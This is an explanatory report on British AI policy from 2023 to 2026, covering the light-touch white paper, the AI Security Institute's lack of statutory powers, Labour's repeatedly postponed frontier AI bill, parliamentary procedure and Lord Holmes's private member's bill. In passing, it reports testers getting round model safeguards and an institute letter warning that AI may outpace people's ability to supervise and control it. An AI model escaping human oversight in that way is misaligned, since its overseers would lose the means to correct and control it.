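# Parliamentary and civil-society resistance to Britain's light-touch AI policy, 2024 to 2025

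## Britain's approach to AI and how Parliament can challenge it

The United Kingdom has no general law on artificial intelligence. Since 2023 its governments have taken a light-touch approach, leaving AI to the regulators that already oversee medicines, finance, communications and other sectors, and relying on voluntary pledges from companies for frontier AI. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. Labour won power in July 2024 and said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had published no bill. By then peers, committees of MPs, campaign groups and the creative industries had all pressed for binding legislation, meaning duties that an Act of Parliament sets and a regulator or court can enforce. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee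 found in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the country still had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety.

### The white paper and the 2024 response

The policy goes back to the UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of policy plans) that Rishi Sunak's Conservative ministers presented to Parliament in March 2023. They set out five principles for AI in every sector:

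- safety, security and robustness
- appropriate transparency and explainability
- fairness
- accountability and governance
- contestability and redress

Ministers ruled out a new AI regulator and left existing regulators to apply the principles, each in its own field. They also chose not to give the principles statutory force, at least at first, so a regulator that ignored them would not break any new law.

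Ministers reasoned that the danger of an AI system depends mostly on how people use it. A chatbot poses little risk when it summarises a long article but much more when it gives medical advice, so they wanted to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. They also feared that early legislation would burden businesses and slow the state's response to a fast-moving technology. However, they expected to place a duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles after an initial period, "when parliamentary time allows", unless monitoring showed that the scheme worked without one.

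After a twelve-week consultation, the UK government confirmed its approach in February 2024 in its formal response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). The principles remained non-statutory and "under review". Regulators got £10 million to build their expertise, and ministers asked a number of them to publish their plans for AI by the end of April.

In the same response, ministers accepted that the most capable general-purpose models do not fit a system that regulates AI by how it is used. These models have so many uses that no single regulator's remit covers them, and the firms that deploy them may be poorly placed to find or fix faults that arose in training. In the government's hypothetical example, an accountancy firm buys a recruitment tool from a British supplier, which built it on a model that a foreign company had trained on biased employment data. If a rejected candidate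 then claims discrimination, the law tends to hold the accountancy firm liable, the last company in the supply chain and the one least able to fix the model.

The government concluded from this that every country would eventually need binding measures for the developers of such models. It outlined how a law might identify those developers, based on the computing power used to train a model and the model's scores on tests of risky capabilities. But ministers would legislate only if existing safeguards had become inadequate, if they could not be confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively, if existing legal powers could not deal with the risk, and if a new law would reduce risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition. These conditions are matters of judgement, with no dates or numerical thresholds, so a cautious government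 could find them unmet for years. Still, the government had accepted the case in principle for a frontier AI law as official policy before Labour took office, and much of the later dispute was about when to introduce one.

### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, is the closest thing Britain has to a supervisor of frontier AI. Sunak's government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle (2025), Labour's first technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee in February 2025 that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime.

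AISI has technical staff but no legal powers over developers. The UK government said in its 2024 response that the institute "is not a regulator". If its testers find a dangerous capability, they raise it with the developer and work with the rest of government, but they cannot demand access to a model, order changes to it or stop its release. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a written answer to a parliamentary question, the minister Kanishka Narayan described the testing as a "voluntary collaboration" and said AISI had tested over 30 models since 2023.

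Voluntary cooperation has quickly given the institute a lot of access. The MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called the institute's work "invaluable" and credited this cooperation with making it possible, but added that it guarantees neither access before release nor any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. *Safety first?*, a spring 2024 critique by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had already argued for replacing the voluntary arrangement with statutory powers.

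Events in 2026 gave that criticism more weight. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a transcript of a Lords exchange in June, records a peer's complaint that AISI had found ways around the safeguards on two models from the American company Anthropic before their launch, and that Anthropic had released a model regardless. The minister confirmed that the tests took place before launch. The peer's account of the findings does not establish what Anthropic fixed between the tests and the release, but nobody disputed that AISI lacked the power to delay a release. Later that year, the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from certain frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, and AISI had resumed its tests by October. A British statute would not automatically have overridden the American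 restrictions, but it would have given AISI a legal claim if a company refused access.

### Three meanings of "AI regulation"

People in this dispute use "AI regulation" for three different things, and some of the confusion in it comes from sliding between them.

Safety duties on frontier developers, such as testing for dangerous capabilities or reporting serious incidents, would fall on very few companies and would apply to the model itself, before a hospital or an employer uses it. Labour promised duties of this kind in July 2024, and a later ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website described them as binding requirements on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI systems". The promised law would have built on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made voluntarily at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

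Rules for AI use across the economy cover, for example, a bank that scores loan applications by algorithm or an employer that uses one to sift CVs. Britain already has plenty of law that applies to such uses, in data protection, equality, employment and consumer safety. The argument is over whether regulators apply it well enough and whether it leaves gaps.

Copyright rules for training data decide whether a company may copy books, songs and journalism to train a model without permission, and what copying it must disclose. The Intellectual Property Office, the government agency for copyright and patents, had brought rights holders and developers together to write a voluntary code. In February 2024 the government conceded that they would not agree on one, and ministers took over the matter. Most of the later dispute was over a proposed text and data mining opt-out, which would let developers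 train on copyright works unless the rights holder objected.

In July 2025 a parliamentarian asked whether the technology secretary planned to give AISI statutory powers, which is a question about frontier developers. The written reply by Feryal Clark, a junior minister, *AI Security Institute* (2025), restated the view that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. That view concerns AI in the economy, and a minister can hold it sincerely without answering the question about frontier developers. The three subjects also attract different supporters. A novelist angry about unlicensed training may have no opinion on biological weapons tests, and a campaigner against superintelligent AI may not care who gets the royalties.

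### How a bill becomes law, and why most private ones do not

Parliament has two chambers, the elected House of Commons, with 650 MPs, and the unelected House of Lords, whose members are peers. A bill can start in either. A clerk announces the bill at first reading, and members debate its principle at second reading. In committee, members go through the text clause by clause. The House considers further amendments at report stage and the bill as a whole for a final time at third reading. The other House then repeats the process. When both have agreed on the same text, the monarch gives royal assent and the bill becomes an Act. A bill must normally complete all these stages within one session, a period of roughly a year that opens with the King's Speech, in which the government lists the laws it intends to pass. Most bills unfinished at the end of a session fail.

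The standing orders of the House of Commons give government business priority on all but a limited number of days, and ministers choose which bills they introduce and when. No vote, petition or committee report can oblige them to introduce one. This is the central difficulty for anyone who wants a frontier AI law, because nearly every tool Parliament has works on a bill that already exists.

The exception is the private member's bill, which an MP or peer who is not a minister can introduce. In the Commons such bills normally get 13 Fridays a session. Twenty MPs win places in a ballot, and only the handful at the top can count on a full debate. An opponent can talk until time runs out, and supporters can end the debate early only if 100 MPs vote with them, on a day when most MPs are in their constituencies. A bill that has had no debate can go through without a vote at the end of the day,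 but a single MP can stop it by shouting "object". A peer's bill may pass the Lords comfortably, since the government seldom opposes it there, but it then needs an MP to adopt it and has to wait behind the Commons' own bills.

Ministers can also block bills that involve spending. The House of Commons' *Financial Privilege* explains that such a bill needs a money resolution, a separate Commons vote to authorise the expense. Only a minister can propose one. An AI authority would need staff and premises, so a private member's bill to create one could not get far without the government's agreement. The private members' bills that do become law are mostly modest measures that ministers support.

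Members who cannot get their own bill through can try to amend one of the government's. The amendment has to fall within the bill's scope, so a member campaigning for AI safety must wait for a bill on data, crime or cyber security that is broad enough to include it. Peers have more opportunity to do this than MPs, because the Lords does not normally impose time limits on debate and any peer who tables an admissible amendment can have it debated.

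A select committee is a cross-party group of MPs, peers or both that takes evidence and publishes recommendations. Each departmental committee in the Commons examines the spending, administration and policy of one ministry. It can call for witnesses and documents, and governments customarily answer its reports within about two months, but it cannot make a minister accept its recommendations. It can, however, get a minister's answer on the record. When the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Michelle Donelan, then the Conservative technology secretary, whether she expected an AI bill in the 2023–24 session, she said no. Committees sometimes have to push for access. In September 2026 the chair of the Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to AISI's director to press for a meeting that MPs had requested almost two months before.

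### When the Lords and the Commons disagree

Labour won 411 seats at the July 2024 election, according to Full Fact's *The 2024 general election* (2024). Some outlets gave 412 because they counted the Speaker, a former Labour MP. The Conservatives had 121 and the Liberal Democrats 72. UK-Elect, an election data service, put Labour's majority at 172, or 174 with the Speaker. With a majority of that size, about 90 Labour MPs would have had to vote with the opposition to defeat the government.

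In the Lords, by contrast, no party held a majority. The chamber had 784 members around the time of the election, according to ElectionGuide. UK Parliament's *Lords membership* for June 2026 still shows no majority, with 215 Labour peers out of 767, against 242 Conservatives and 154 crossbenchers, who belong to no party group. The government lost votes when enough Conservatives and crossbenchers combined against it. On 9 July 2025, for instance, peers defeated it by 284 votes to 239 on the hereditary peers bill, with 251 Conservatives on the winning side, according to UK Parliament's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Bill* (2025) page.

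MPs can reverse a government defeat in the Lords. The bill then passes between the Houses until they agree on a text, a stage known as ping-pong. Peers usually give way after a round or two. The Institute for Government's *Parliamentary ping pong* describes the Lords' normal aim as asking MPs "are you sure?", since peers are wary of frustrating an elected House. However, the Open Data Institute's *Parliamentary ping pong gets serious* (2025) counted 14 bills since 1997 that had begun in the Lords and needed three or more rounds, and two of them reached five.

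The Commons can cut short the exchange between the two Houses by invoking financial privilege, its right to reject a Lords amendment because it affects public money. The Clerk of Legislation, an impartial official, decides which amendments have that effect, and the government has no say. The Commons can still accept these amendments, and between 2009 and 2012 it accepted 223 of 266. But if the government wants one rejected and its MPs vote that way, the Commons gives privilege as its only reason, whatever the real objection. By convention, peers should not then send back an amendment that "invites the same response", but they can redraft it. In Westminster Brief's *National Insurance Contributions (Employer Pensions Contributions) Bill*, another Lords transcript, an opposition speaker says that privilege has left her side unable to insist on its amendments, and puts forward new ones.

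"Double insistence" occurs when one House insists on an amendment that the other has rejected, the other insists on its rejection, and neither offers an alternative. According to a ministerial statement in Hansard (2004), the official record of debates, the bill is then normally lost, though the Houses can vary the procedure to save it. To avoid this, both sides keep changing their wording. The Hansard Society's *Ping pong and packaging* describes how they bundle replies into packages that disguise how little they have conceded.

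The Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 let the Commons pass most bills without the Lords' consent after a delay of about a year. *Section 2 of the Parliament Act 1911* (2019), a guide from the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel for the lawyers who draft government bills, sets out the conditions. The Commons must pass the same bill in two successive sessions, with at least a year between its second reading in the first session and its final passage through the Commons in the second. It must also send the bill to the Lords at least a month before each session ends. Only seven Acts have become law this way.

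Ministers cannot use the Parliament Acts to pass a bill that began in the Lords. The 1911 Act requires the Commons to have "sent up" the bill to the Lords in both sessions, and the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel concludes that section 2 "cannot apply to Bills introduced in the Lords". To override peers who kept resisting, ministers would have to introduce a new bill in the Commons, and the year's delay would start only then. The Data (Use and Access) Bill, the main focus of the dispute over AI and copyright in 2025, had begun in the Lords.

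## The frontier AI bill the government promised and postponed

The government never published a text of its frontier AI bill. Outsiders know about its contents from Labour politicians' public remarks and from press reports based on unnamed sources. The press reports are more specific than the official documents.

### What the bill was meant to do

Labour's plans began in opposition. Peter Kyle, the shadow science secretary, wanted companies to report when they intended to train a model beyond certain capabilities, test their models under independent oversight and keep them secure against theft. In February 2024 he said that a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test data, according to *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*, a briefing by the law firm Bird & Bird. Labour did not plan to disrupt the existing voluntary codes,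 according to *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, a guide by another law firm, Osborne Clarke. The party wanted to give companies' safety commitments legal force and make sure that they kept them.

Kyle held to this in office. At a conference in November 2024, he said the bill would make the voluntary agreements on testing legally binding and make AISI an arm's-length body, more independent of ministers. He expected to legislate within the following year.

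Unnamed sources told the press that ministers had in mind a short law requiring developers to hand over their large models to AISI for testing. The government never set out that duty in a published document, and ministers may have changed their minds before anyone drafted a clause.

A duty to hand over a model is much stronger than a duty to share test data, because it lets AISI choose the tests, and AISI may find what the company missed or did not look for. If the company only has to share data, it chooses and runs the tests, and the government learns only what the company found.

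Even so, the bill as the press described it would have let AISI test models but not stop their release, so AISI could not have held back the Anthropic model that a peer complained about in June 2026. The bill would have mattered more in September 2026, when the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Declining a test is legal under a voluntary system but would have broken the law under the reported bill. In LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson responded that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic, and that it had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The spokesperson did not say whether AISI had seen the Anthropic model.

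The government published no draft bill, so it is unclear which models would have counted as large, or whether the duty would have covered a model that an American company trained abroad and sold in Britain. Ministers also did not say whether AISI would have to finish its tests before a model's release, or what penalty a company would face for refusing. The Conservative government had outlined how a law might identify the relevant developers, but Labour published nothing equivalent.

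### The manifesto and the 2024 King's Speech

In its manifesto of 13 June 2024, Labour formally pledged "binding regulation" for the "handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as LBC's *Labour commits to introducing AI regulation for tech giants* (2024) reported that day. It also promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes, but gave no date for either measure.

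Euronews (2024) reported that the new government was widely expected to use the King's Speech on 17 July to announce a law similar to the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Such a law would have gone beyond the manifesto, since the EU act covers far more than a handful of developers. But the King did not announce even a narrow bill, and said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models.

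The UK government's *The King's Speech 2024* (2024) gives the name of each planned bill in square brackets after the passage that announces it, but no bill is named after the sentence about AI. The sentence directly before it, on employment rights, ends with "[Employment Rights Bill]". Ministers also left an AI bill out of the background briefing notes, which list the planned bills. The law firm Taylor Wessing found that omission odd in its summary, *UK AI, data and cybersecurity legislation announced in King's Speech* (2024). Bird & Bird could find nothing in the speech or the notes about what the law would contain.

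Labour had been in office for less than two weeks, so it was understandable that it had no draft ready. The government kept the manifesto's focus on the developers of the most powerful models rather than returning to rules for AI in general. But it weakened the commitment by promising only to "seek to establish" the right law, which ministers could do for years without breaking their promise.

### Missed dates in 2024 and 2025

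The table sets the main promises and forecasts against what followed.

| Date | Promise or forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Labour's manifesto pledges "binding regulation" of the leading developers | No bill by December 2026 |
| July 2024 | The government will "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" | No AI bill on the list for the session |
| Late 2024 | Unnamed sources expect a bill before Christmas | By February 2025 the forecast has moved to summer 2025 at the earliest |
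| November 2024 | Kyle expects to legislate within the following year | No bill in 2025 |
| April 2025 | Vallance says the government will consult "later this year" | No consultation in 2025 |
| June 2025 | Kyle plans a "comprehensive" bill that includes copyright | No AI bill in the King's Speech of May 2026 |
| September 2026 | Officials threaten developers with legislation on transparency | No bill by December 2026 |
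| November 2026 | Burnham wants common international principles before a domestic law | No timetable for a bill |

The Christmas and summer dates came from unnamed sources, and ministers never announced either, so the government did not break a public promise to publish by Christmas. The sources linked the delay to the new American administration, a claim that needs separate examination. The fullest on-the-record evidence is a series of answers that Patrick Vallance, the science minister, gave in the House of Lords to Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer with his own AI bill. Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes Hansard, has collected the answers.

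On 10 February 2025 Holmes asked what plans the government had to legislate that year. Vallance replied that the government was "developing legislative proposals" for the most powerful systems, as the manifesto had promised, but gave no date. That same month, seven months after the King's Speech, he told MPs much more plainly that "there is no bill at the moment". The two statements are compatible, since officials can develop proposals without having a draft, but ministers had nothing for Parliament to examine.

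On 29 April Vallance said that the government remained committed to AI legislation and "will launch a consultation later this year", but he gave no date for a bill. By 5 June the commitment to consult had become a "hope to launch a public consultation before the end of the year". On 21 July ministers were still preparing the consultation and would update Parliament "in due course". Holmes said he had hoped to read it over the summer. On 3 September he asked whether it would appear that month. Vallance said that it would not, and that he could not confirm anything beyond that.

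In a consultation, ministers publish their proposals and study the replies before they settle the text of a bill. The consultation on the frontier AI bill had not begun by September, so the bill was still many months from Parliament, despite ministers' stated commitment to it. Consulting was reasonable for a law on such a new subject, but the government spent most of a year announcing a consultation and never opened it.

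### A wider bill

Holmes and Vallance were also talking about different laws. Holmes wanted rules for AI across the whole economy. He gave the example of jobseekers who fail to reach a shortlist because of an algorithm and do not know that an employer has used one. In April and June Vallance answered that existing regulators would deal with AI in their own fields and that a new industry of assurance firms would check whether AI products performed as their makers claimed. He kept legislation for the newest models, and for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence if they arrived. (The first term usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, the second AI that far exceeds them.)

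By July he was describing the law more broadly, saying it would prepare Britain for AI security risks while "making sure that our statute book is ready for the ...". When Holmes pointed out that no regulator was responsible for hiring, Vallance accepted that some aspects of AI "need to be looked at across AI generally" and gave this as a reason for the consultation. He did not promise a general AI law, but it had become hard to tell whether ministers were still planning a short law for a handful of companies.

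In June 2025 Kyle was already planning to replace the short bill with a "comprehensive" one that would cover copyright as well as safety, after peers had repeatedly defeated the government over copyright in the Data (Use and Access) Bill. He meant to introduce it in the next session of Parliament, a delay of about a year.

Combining AI safety and copyright in one bill delayed the safety duties, because ministers could not publish them until they had settled the much harder dispute over copyright. A testing requirement would have applied to a few companies that were already cooperating with AISI. The copyright question set most of the country's writers, musicians and publishers against the technology industry, and the government had already failed once to broker a voluntary code between them. A combined bill did have advantages, since ministers needed an answer on copyright anyway and the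 famous, well-organised creative industries would have backed a law that also contained safety duties.

Liz Kendall replaced Kyle as technology secretary in September 2025, when the promised bill still had no text and no date. The government did not revive the short bill under Kendall, and the year ended without a consultation.

### No AI bill in the 2026 King's Speech

On 13 May 2026, the King opened the session for which Kyle had planned his comprehensive bill. The UK government's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026) lists 27 bills, including one draft, but no AI bill, and the words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the speech. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, called the omission conspicuous because the government had "repeatedly committed to new AI legislation of some form".

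A bill was still possible despite the omission. The speech ended with the usual line that "other measures will be laid before you", and governments do introduce bills they have not announced. But ministers had stated an aim in 2024, which they dropped in 2026 without explaining why in the speech.

The closest bill on the list to a frontier AI bill was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. These organisations must report serious attacks within 24 hours and face higher fines if they neglect security. The bill would require a hospital to defend itself better against an attacker who uses AI, but it would not require the company that built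 the attacker's model to test it or show it to anyone.

Keir Starmer was already in serious political trouble when the King spoke, and by late July Andy Burnham had succeeded him as prime minister. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that the new administration had disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had promised the bill. Burnham did raise AI's standing by giving Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a seat in the Cabinet. He later admitted to MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to do this, but said he was now extremely relieved that he had, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

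### Burnham puts international agreement first

In September 2026 Burnham told the United Nations General Assembly that Britain would seek "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, and would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to get them. Officials meanwhile told AI companies that Britain expected full visibility of new models, and threatened to legislate if it did not get it. LBC's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports the threat but does not name the officials or describe the law they had in mind. The threat suggests that the government was holding a bill in reserve in case companies stopped cooperating, whereas Labour's manifesto had promised to regulate them whether they cooperated or not.

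Ministers were also cautious about mandatory testing when other countries proposed it. More than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, backed a Finnish-led declaration calling for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* reported that Britain had not signed it. The short bill of 2024, however, would have imposed a similar requirement in Britain.

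At Labour's conference soon afterwards, Narayan gave a different reason for not legislating. He claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

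This argument is weak. John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed. Training on unlicensed work is unlikely to be a crime, though the owners can sue, and that risk depends on where the training happens. When the picture agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London, it had to abandon its claim about training because it had no evidence that any took place in Britain. A company that trains its model in America and sells it to British customers can avoid the obstacle Narayan described. The promised bill was for these models, which AISI already tests.

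On 20 November the government replied to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose MPs and peers had called in September for a comprehensive AI law. Ministers did not commit to a dedicated bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory basis for AISI, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. They said they would keep the current framework under review, much as the Conservatives had said about their principles in February 2024.

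Ten days later Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the Commons select committee chairs, which questions the prime minister. He read from a letter that AISI had sent him over the weekend. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. It was highly uncertain how far the process would go, but believed that unless something changed, AI might advance beyond people's ability to supervise and control it. Burnham also told the MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

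He proposed four principles for an international agreement, which he called the Manchester Compact:

- people must keep control of AI systems, and be able to tell when one is going wrong and step in
- developers must tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly
- independent experts must be able to check whether developers are managing those risks
- AI should do good, and developers should keep it out of the hands of bad actors

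Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, published a transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), in which the prime minister says that the independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". Byrne asked whether the companies would accept such principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence. Burnham replied that he had been speaking to the leading companies directly, and that some people in the industry now thought governments needed to intervene. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair.

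Much of this overlaps with what Kyle had wanted to put into law. He had also called for independent oversight of testing and for developers to disclose what they knew about their models. An Act of Parliament could have obliged companies to do these things in Britain, whereas a G20 compact is an agreement between governments, each of which would still have to decide how to make companies comply.

When MPs asked Burnham about a dedicated AI bill, he indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He added that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill contained ways to introduce extra requirements, but accepted that it did not fully address the wider problems of AI. Business Quarter only paraphrases his answer, and the Prime Minister's Office does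 not mention a domestic AI bill in its account of the hearing, so his exact words may have been firmer or looser.

There is a reasonable case for seeking a shared international standard before passing a British law, as Burnham plans. The leading developers are mostly American and Chinese and sell to the whole world, so a shared standard would spare them different rules in each country. Britain could also shape that standard more easily before it put its own rules into law. But the plan delays a British law until other governments agree, and they may never do so. In September, hours before Burnham spoke at the United Nations, Donald Trump said there that the United States, a G20 member, "totally rejects" any global scheme of control for AI.

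Burnham is aiming for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, more than three years after the King first announced that the government would seek to legislate. He accepted that the technology was moving so fast that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before then, but he did not set a date for a British bill.

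## Private members' bills on AI

Two peers and an MP introduced private members' bills on AI. Lord Holmes of Richmond, the Conservative peer who questioned Patrick Vallance about Labour's plans in 2025, introduced one in November 2023 and again in March 2025. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, introduced a bill on public authorities' use of algorithms in September 2024. Two years later, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. None of the four bills became law, and only Sobel's dealt specifically with the most powerful AI systems.

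### What the Holmes bill contained

Holmes introduced his first bill on 22 November 2023, three weeks after Sunak's AI summit at Bletchley Park. The text, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, has nine clauses on five pages. Clauses 1, 4 and 5 cover the new Authority and the main duties on business. They would require ministers to write regulations later, which Parliament could approve or reject but not amend.

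Clause 1 would have required the government to create an AI Authority. Most of its eleven functions involved coordination. It would have made sure that existing regulators took account of AI and treated it consistently, looked for gaps between their remits, and reviewed whether the laws on product safety, privacy and consumer protection still suited the technology. It would also have monitored risks across the economy and accredited independent auditors. The clause gave it no power to license a model or fine a company. Holmes told peers that he did not want a "do-it-all, huge, cumbersome regulator", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL] Debate*. Ministers could have abolished the Authority by regulation, after a consultation and with both Houses' approval.

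Clause 2 copied the five principles of the 2023 white paper almost word for word. Holmes argued that if they were good enough for a white paper, ministers should be willing to put them into law. He added several more principles. A business should be open about its AI, test it thoroughly and obey the law on data protection and intellectual property. AI should not discriminate unlawfully and should meet the needs of poorer, older and disabled people. Any burden on business should be proportionate to its benefits. However, clause 2 required only the Authority to "have regard to" these principles. It placed no duty on companies or existing regulators, although the government had said in the white paper that it expected to place such a duty on regulators eventually.

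Under clause 3, the Authority would have worked with regulators to set up "sandboxes", in which companies test new products on real customers, on a small scale and under supervision. British financial regulators pioneered the idea in 2016, and Holmes said more than 50 jurisdictions had since copied it.

Clause 4 covered every business that "develops, deploys or uses AI". Each would have needed an AI officer to ensure that it used the technology safely, ethically and without bias. Listed companies would also have had to describe their use of AI in their annual reports and name the officer. The clause had no exemption for small firms, so as written it covered a hairdresser with a booking chatbot. Holmes replied that he meant a role, not a full-time job, and that the principle of proportionality would protect start-ups.

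Clause 5 contained the most demanding duties. Anyone involved in training AI would have had to give the Authority a record of all the third-party data and intellectual property they used, and assure it that they had informed consent and had complied with copyright law. Anyone supplying a product or service involving AI would have had to label it, attach "health warnings" and let customers give or refuse consent in advance. Businesses would also have had to let accredited auditors examine their processes and systems.

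Holmes had met 25 organisations from the creative industries, and he told peers that their members wanted AI companies to ask for permission, negotiate and pay. But clause 5 of the bill allowed ministers to treat consent as "express (opt-in) or implied (opt-out)". A minister could therefore have used it to introduce the same kind of opt-out that the creative industries fought a year later.

Clause 6 required the Authority to run a long-term programme of public engagement on AI's risks and opportunities. Holmes said this was probably the most important clause, because he thought people would not trust the technology unless they had a say in it. Clause 7 defined AI, and he said the definition was deliberately broad.

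The bill contained no offences or fines, but clause 8 let ministers create them by regulation, with the approval of both Houses. Clause 9 applied the Act to the whole United Kingdom from the day it passed. Data Protection Report's *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill* (2023) described the bill as "simply a framework" that apparently left important matters to the Secretary of State rather than Parliament. That criticism is fair, because the bill required ministers to make regulations but set no deadline, so a government that disliked the law could have taken years to implement it.

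### What it would have required of a frontier developer

Suppose the bill had passed in 2024 and a company was about to release a new frontier model. On the day the Act took effect, the company would have had nothing new to do, unless it was a listed British company with an annual report to write. Once ministers had made the regulations, it would have had to:

- appoint an AI officer
- give the AI Authority a record of the third-party material in its training data, with assurances about consent and copyright
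- label its products and warn customers about them
- let accredited auditors examine its processes and systems

The bill contained no duty to test a model before release. Thorough testing appeared only among the principles in clause 2, which did not bind companies. A minister could have used the audit duty to require an inspection before release, but was not obliged to. The bill did not specify what auditors should look for, or what would happen if they found something dangerous. It did not mention AISI, then only weeks old, and gave no one the power to delay a release.

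The duty to record training data would probably have been the hardest for frontier developers to meet, since they train their models on huge quantities of text and images from the internet. The record would have helped a novelist find out whether a company had copied her books, but it would not have shown whether a model could help build a biological weapon. The short bill that the press attributed to Labour would have required developers to hand over models to AISI. It would have done much more about dangerous capabilities, but almost nothing about the matters Holmes cared about most.

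### Passage through the Lords in 2024

The Lords gave the bill its second reading on 22 March 2024. Holmes gave social, democratic and economic reasons to legislate. His most concrete argument was that a bank's AI might turn down someone's loan, or a hospital's might decide against a patient waiting for a liver transplant, without either person knowing that AI was involved. He also argued that well-judged regulation attracts investment, and that Britain need not fear moving first because the European Union had already done so with an 892-page act.

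Ministers had repeatedly said they would legislate eventually. Holmes asked what they would know in 12 months about citizens' rights, consumer protection or copyright that they did not already know. He accepted that the Bletchley summit had been a success, but it had concentrated on safety, and he wanted the government to deal with the AI already affecting people's lives. In his closing speech he quoted a Yorkshire saying, "see all, hear all, do nowt", and complained that the government had given itself the means to observe AI but not to act on it.

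Clement-Jones called the bill "an important stake in the ground", in a speech that Parallel Parliament reproduces. He agreed with the Labour peer Viscount Chandos that regulation can stimulate innovation. Lord Davies of Brixton asked which regulators were "relevant" under the bill. Holmes admitted the word was doing "quite heavy lifting" and said it meant any regulator in a sector where people develop or use AI.

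No peer tabled an amendment, so on 24 April the House cancelled the committee stage. The bill reached third reading on 10 May without anyone having gone through it clause by clause. The lack of amendments shows how little opposition the bill met, but it also meant that peers never had to settle whether a hairdresser would need an AI officer, or whether consent meant opt-in or opt-out.

At third reading the Lords added a "privilege amendment", a standard clause declaring that a bill will not cost public money, even when it would. The clause is a courtesy to the Commons, which controls spending, and MPs normally remove it.

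Viscount Camrose, the Conservative technology minister in the Lords, then explained why the government did not support the bill. According to Parallel Parliament, he said ministers were "not ruling out new law" but wanted to understand the risks in each sector before legislating. They were already doing some of what Holmes wanted. They had published regulators' plans for AI on 1 May and set up a unit to monitor risks, and they were planning a steering committee to help regulators work together. They had also put up to £2 million into a service to advise companies whose AI products fell under several regulators.

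These measures overlapped with the coordinating work of the proposed AI Authority, and a government can set them up much faster than it can create a new public body. But it can also end them without asking Parliament, whereas abolishing the Authority would have required a vote in each House. Camrose's stronger point was that a law should address specific risks, whereas clause 4 covered every use of AI at once. But he gave no date or test for deciding when ministers knew enough to legislate. Lord Empey, an Ulster Unionist, told him that Britain was losing the lead Sunak had established. Camrose disagreed and pointed to the coming summit in Seoul.

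Speaking for Labour, then in opposition, Lord Leong said that his party would "urgently introduce binding regulation", and wished the bill well in the Commons. But he endorsed only "the principles behind the Bill", and said that the purpose, form and extent of regulation needed more debate. He also warned that the most powerful models could undermine elections and help terrorists build weapons, and Holmes's bill had no specific rule for either danger. Labour had not promised to adopt the bill, but once in office it did not take the urgent action it had promised.

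The Lords passed the bill that day and sent it to the Commons, where Westminster Brief records no further stage. Twelve days later Sunak called a general election, and the bill fell with the dissolution of Parliament. It would probably have failed even without the election, because the government opposed it and could have withheld a money resolution.

### The second Holmes bill

Holmes reintroduced his bill on 4 March 2025, with Labour in power. It again centred on the AI Authority. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2025* (2025) lists much the same functions for the authority as in the earlier bill, such as monitoring risks, reviewing legislation and accrediting auditors.

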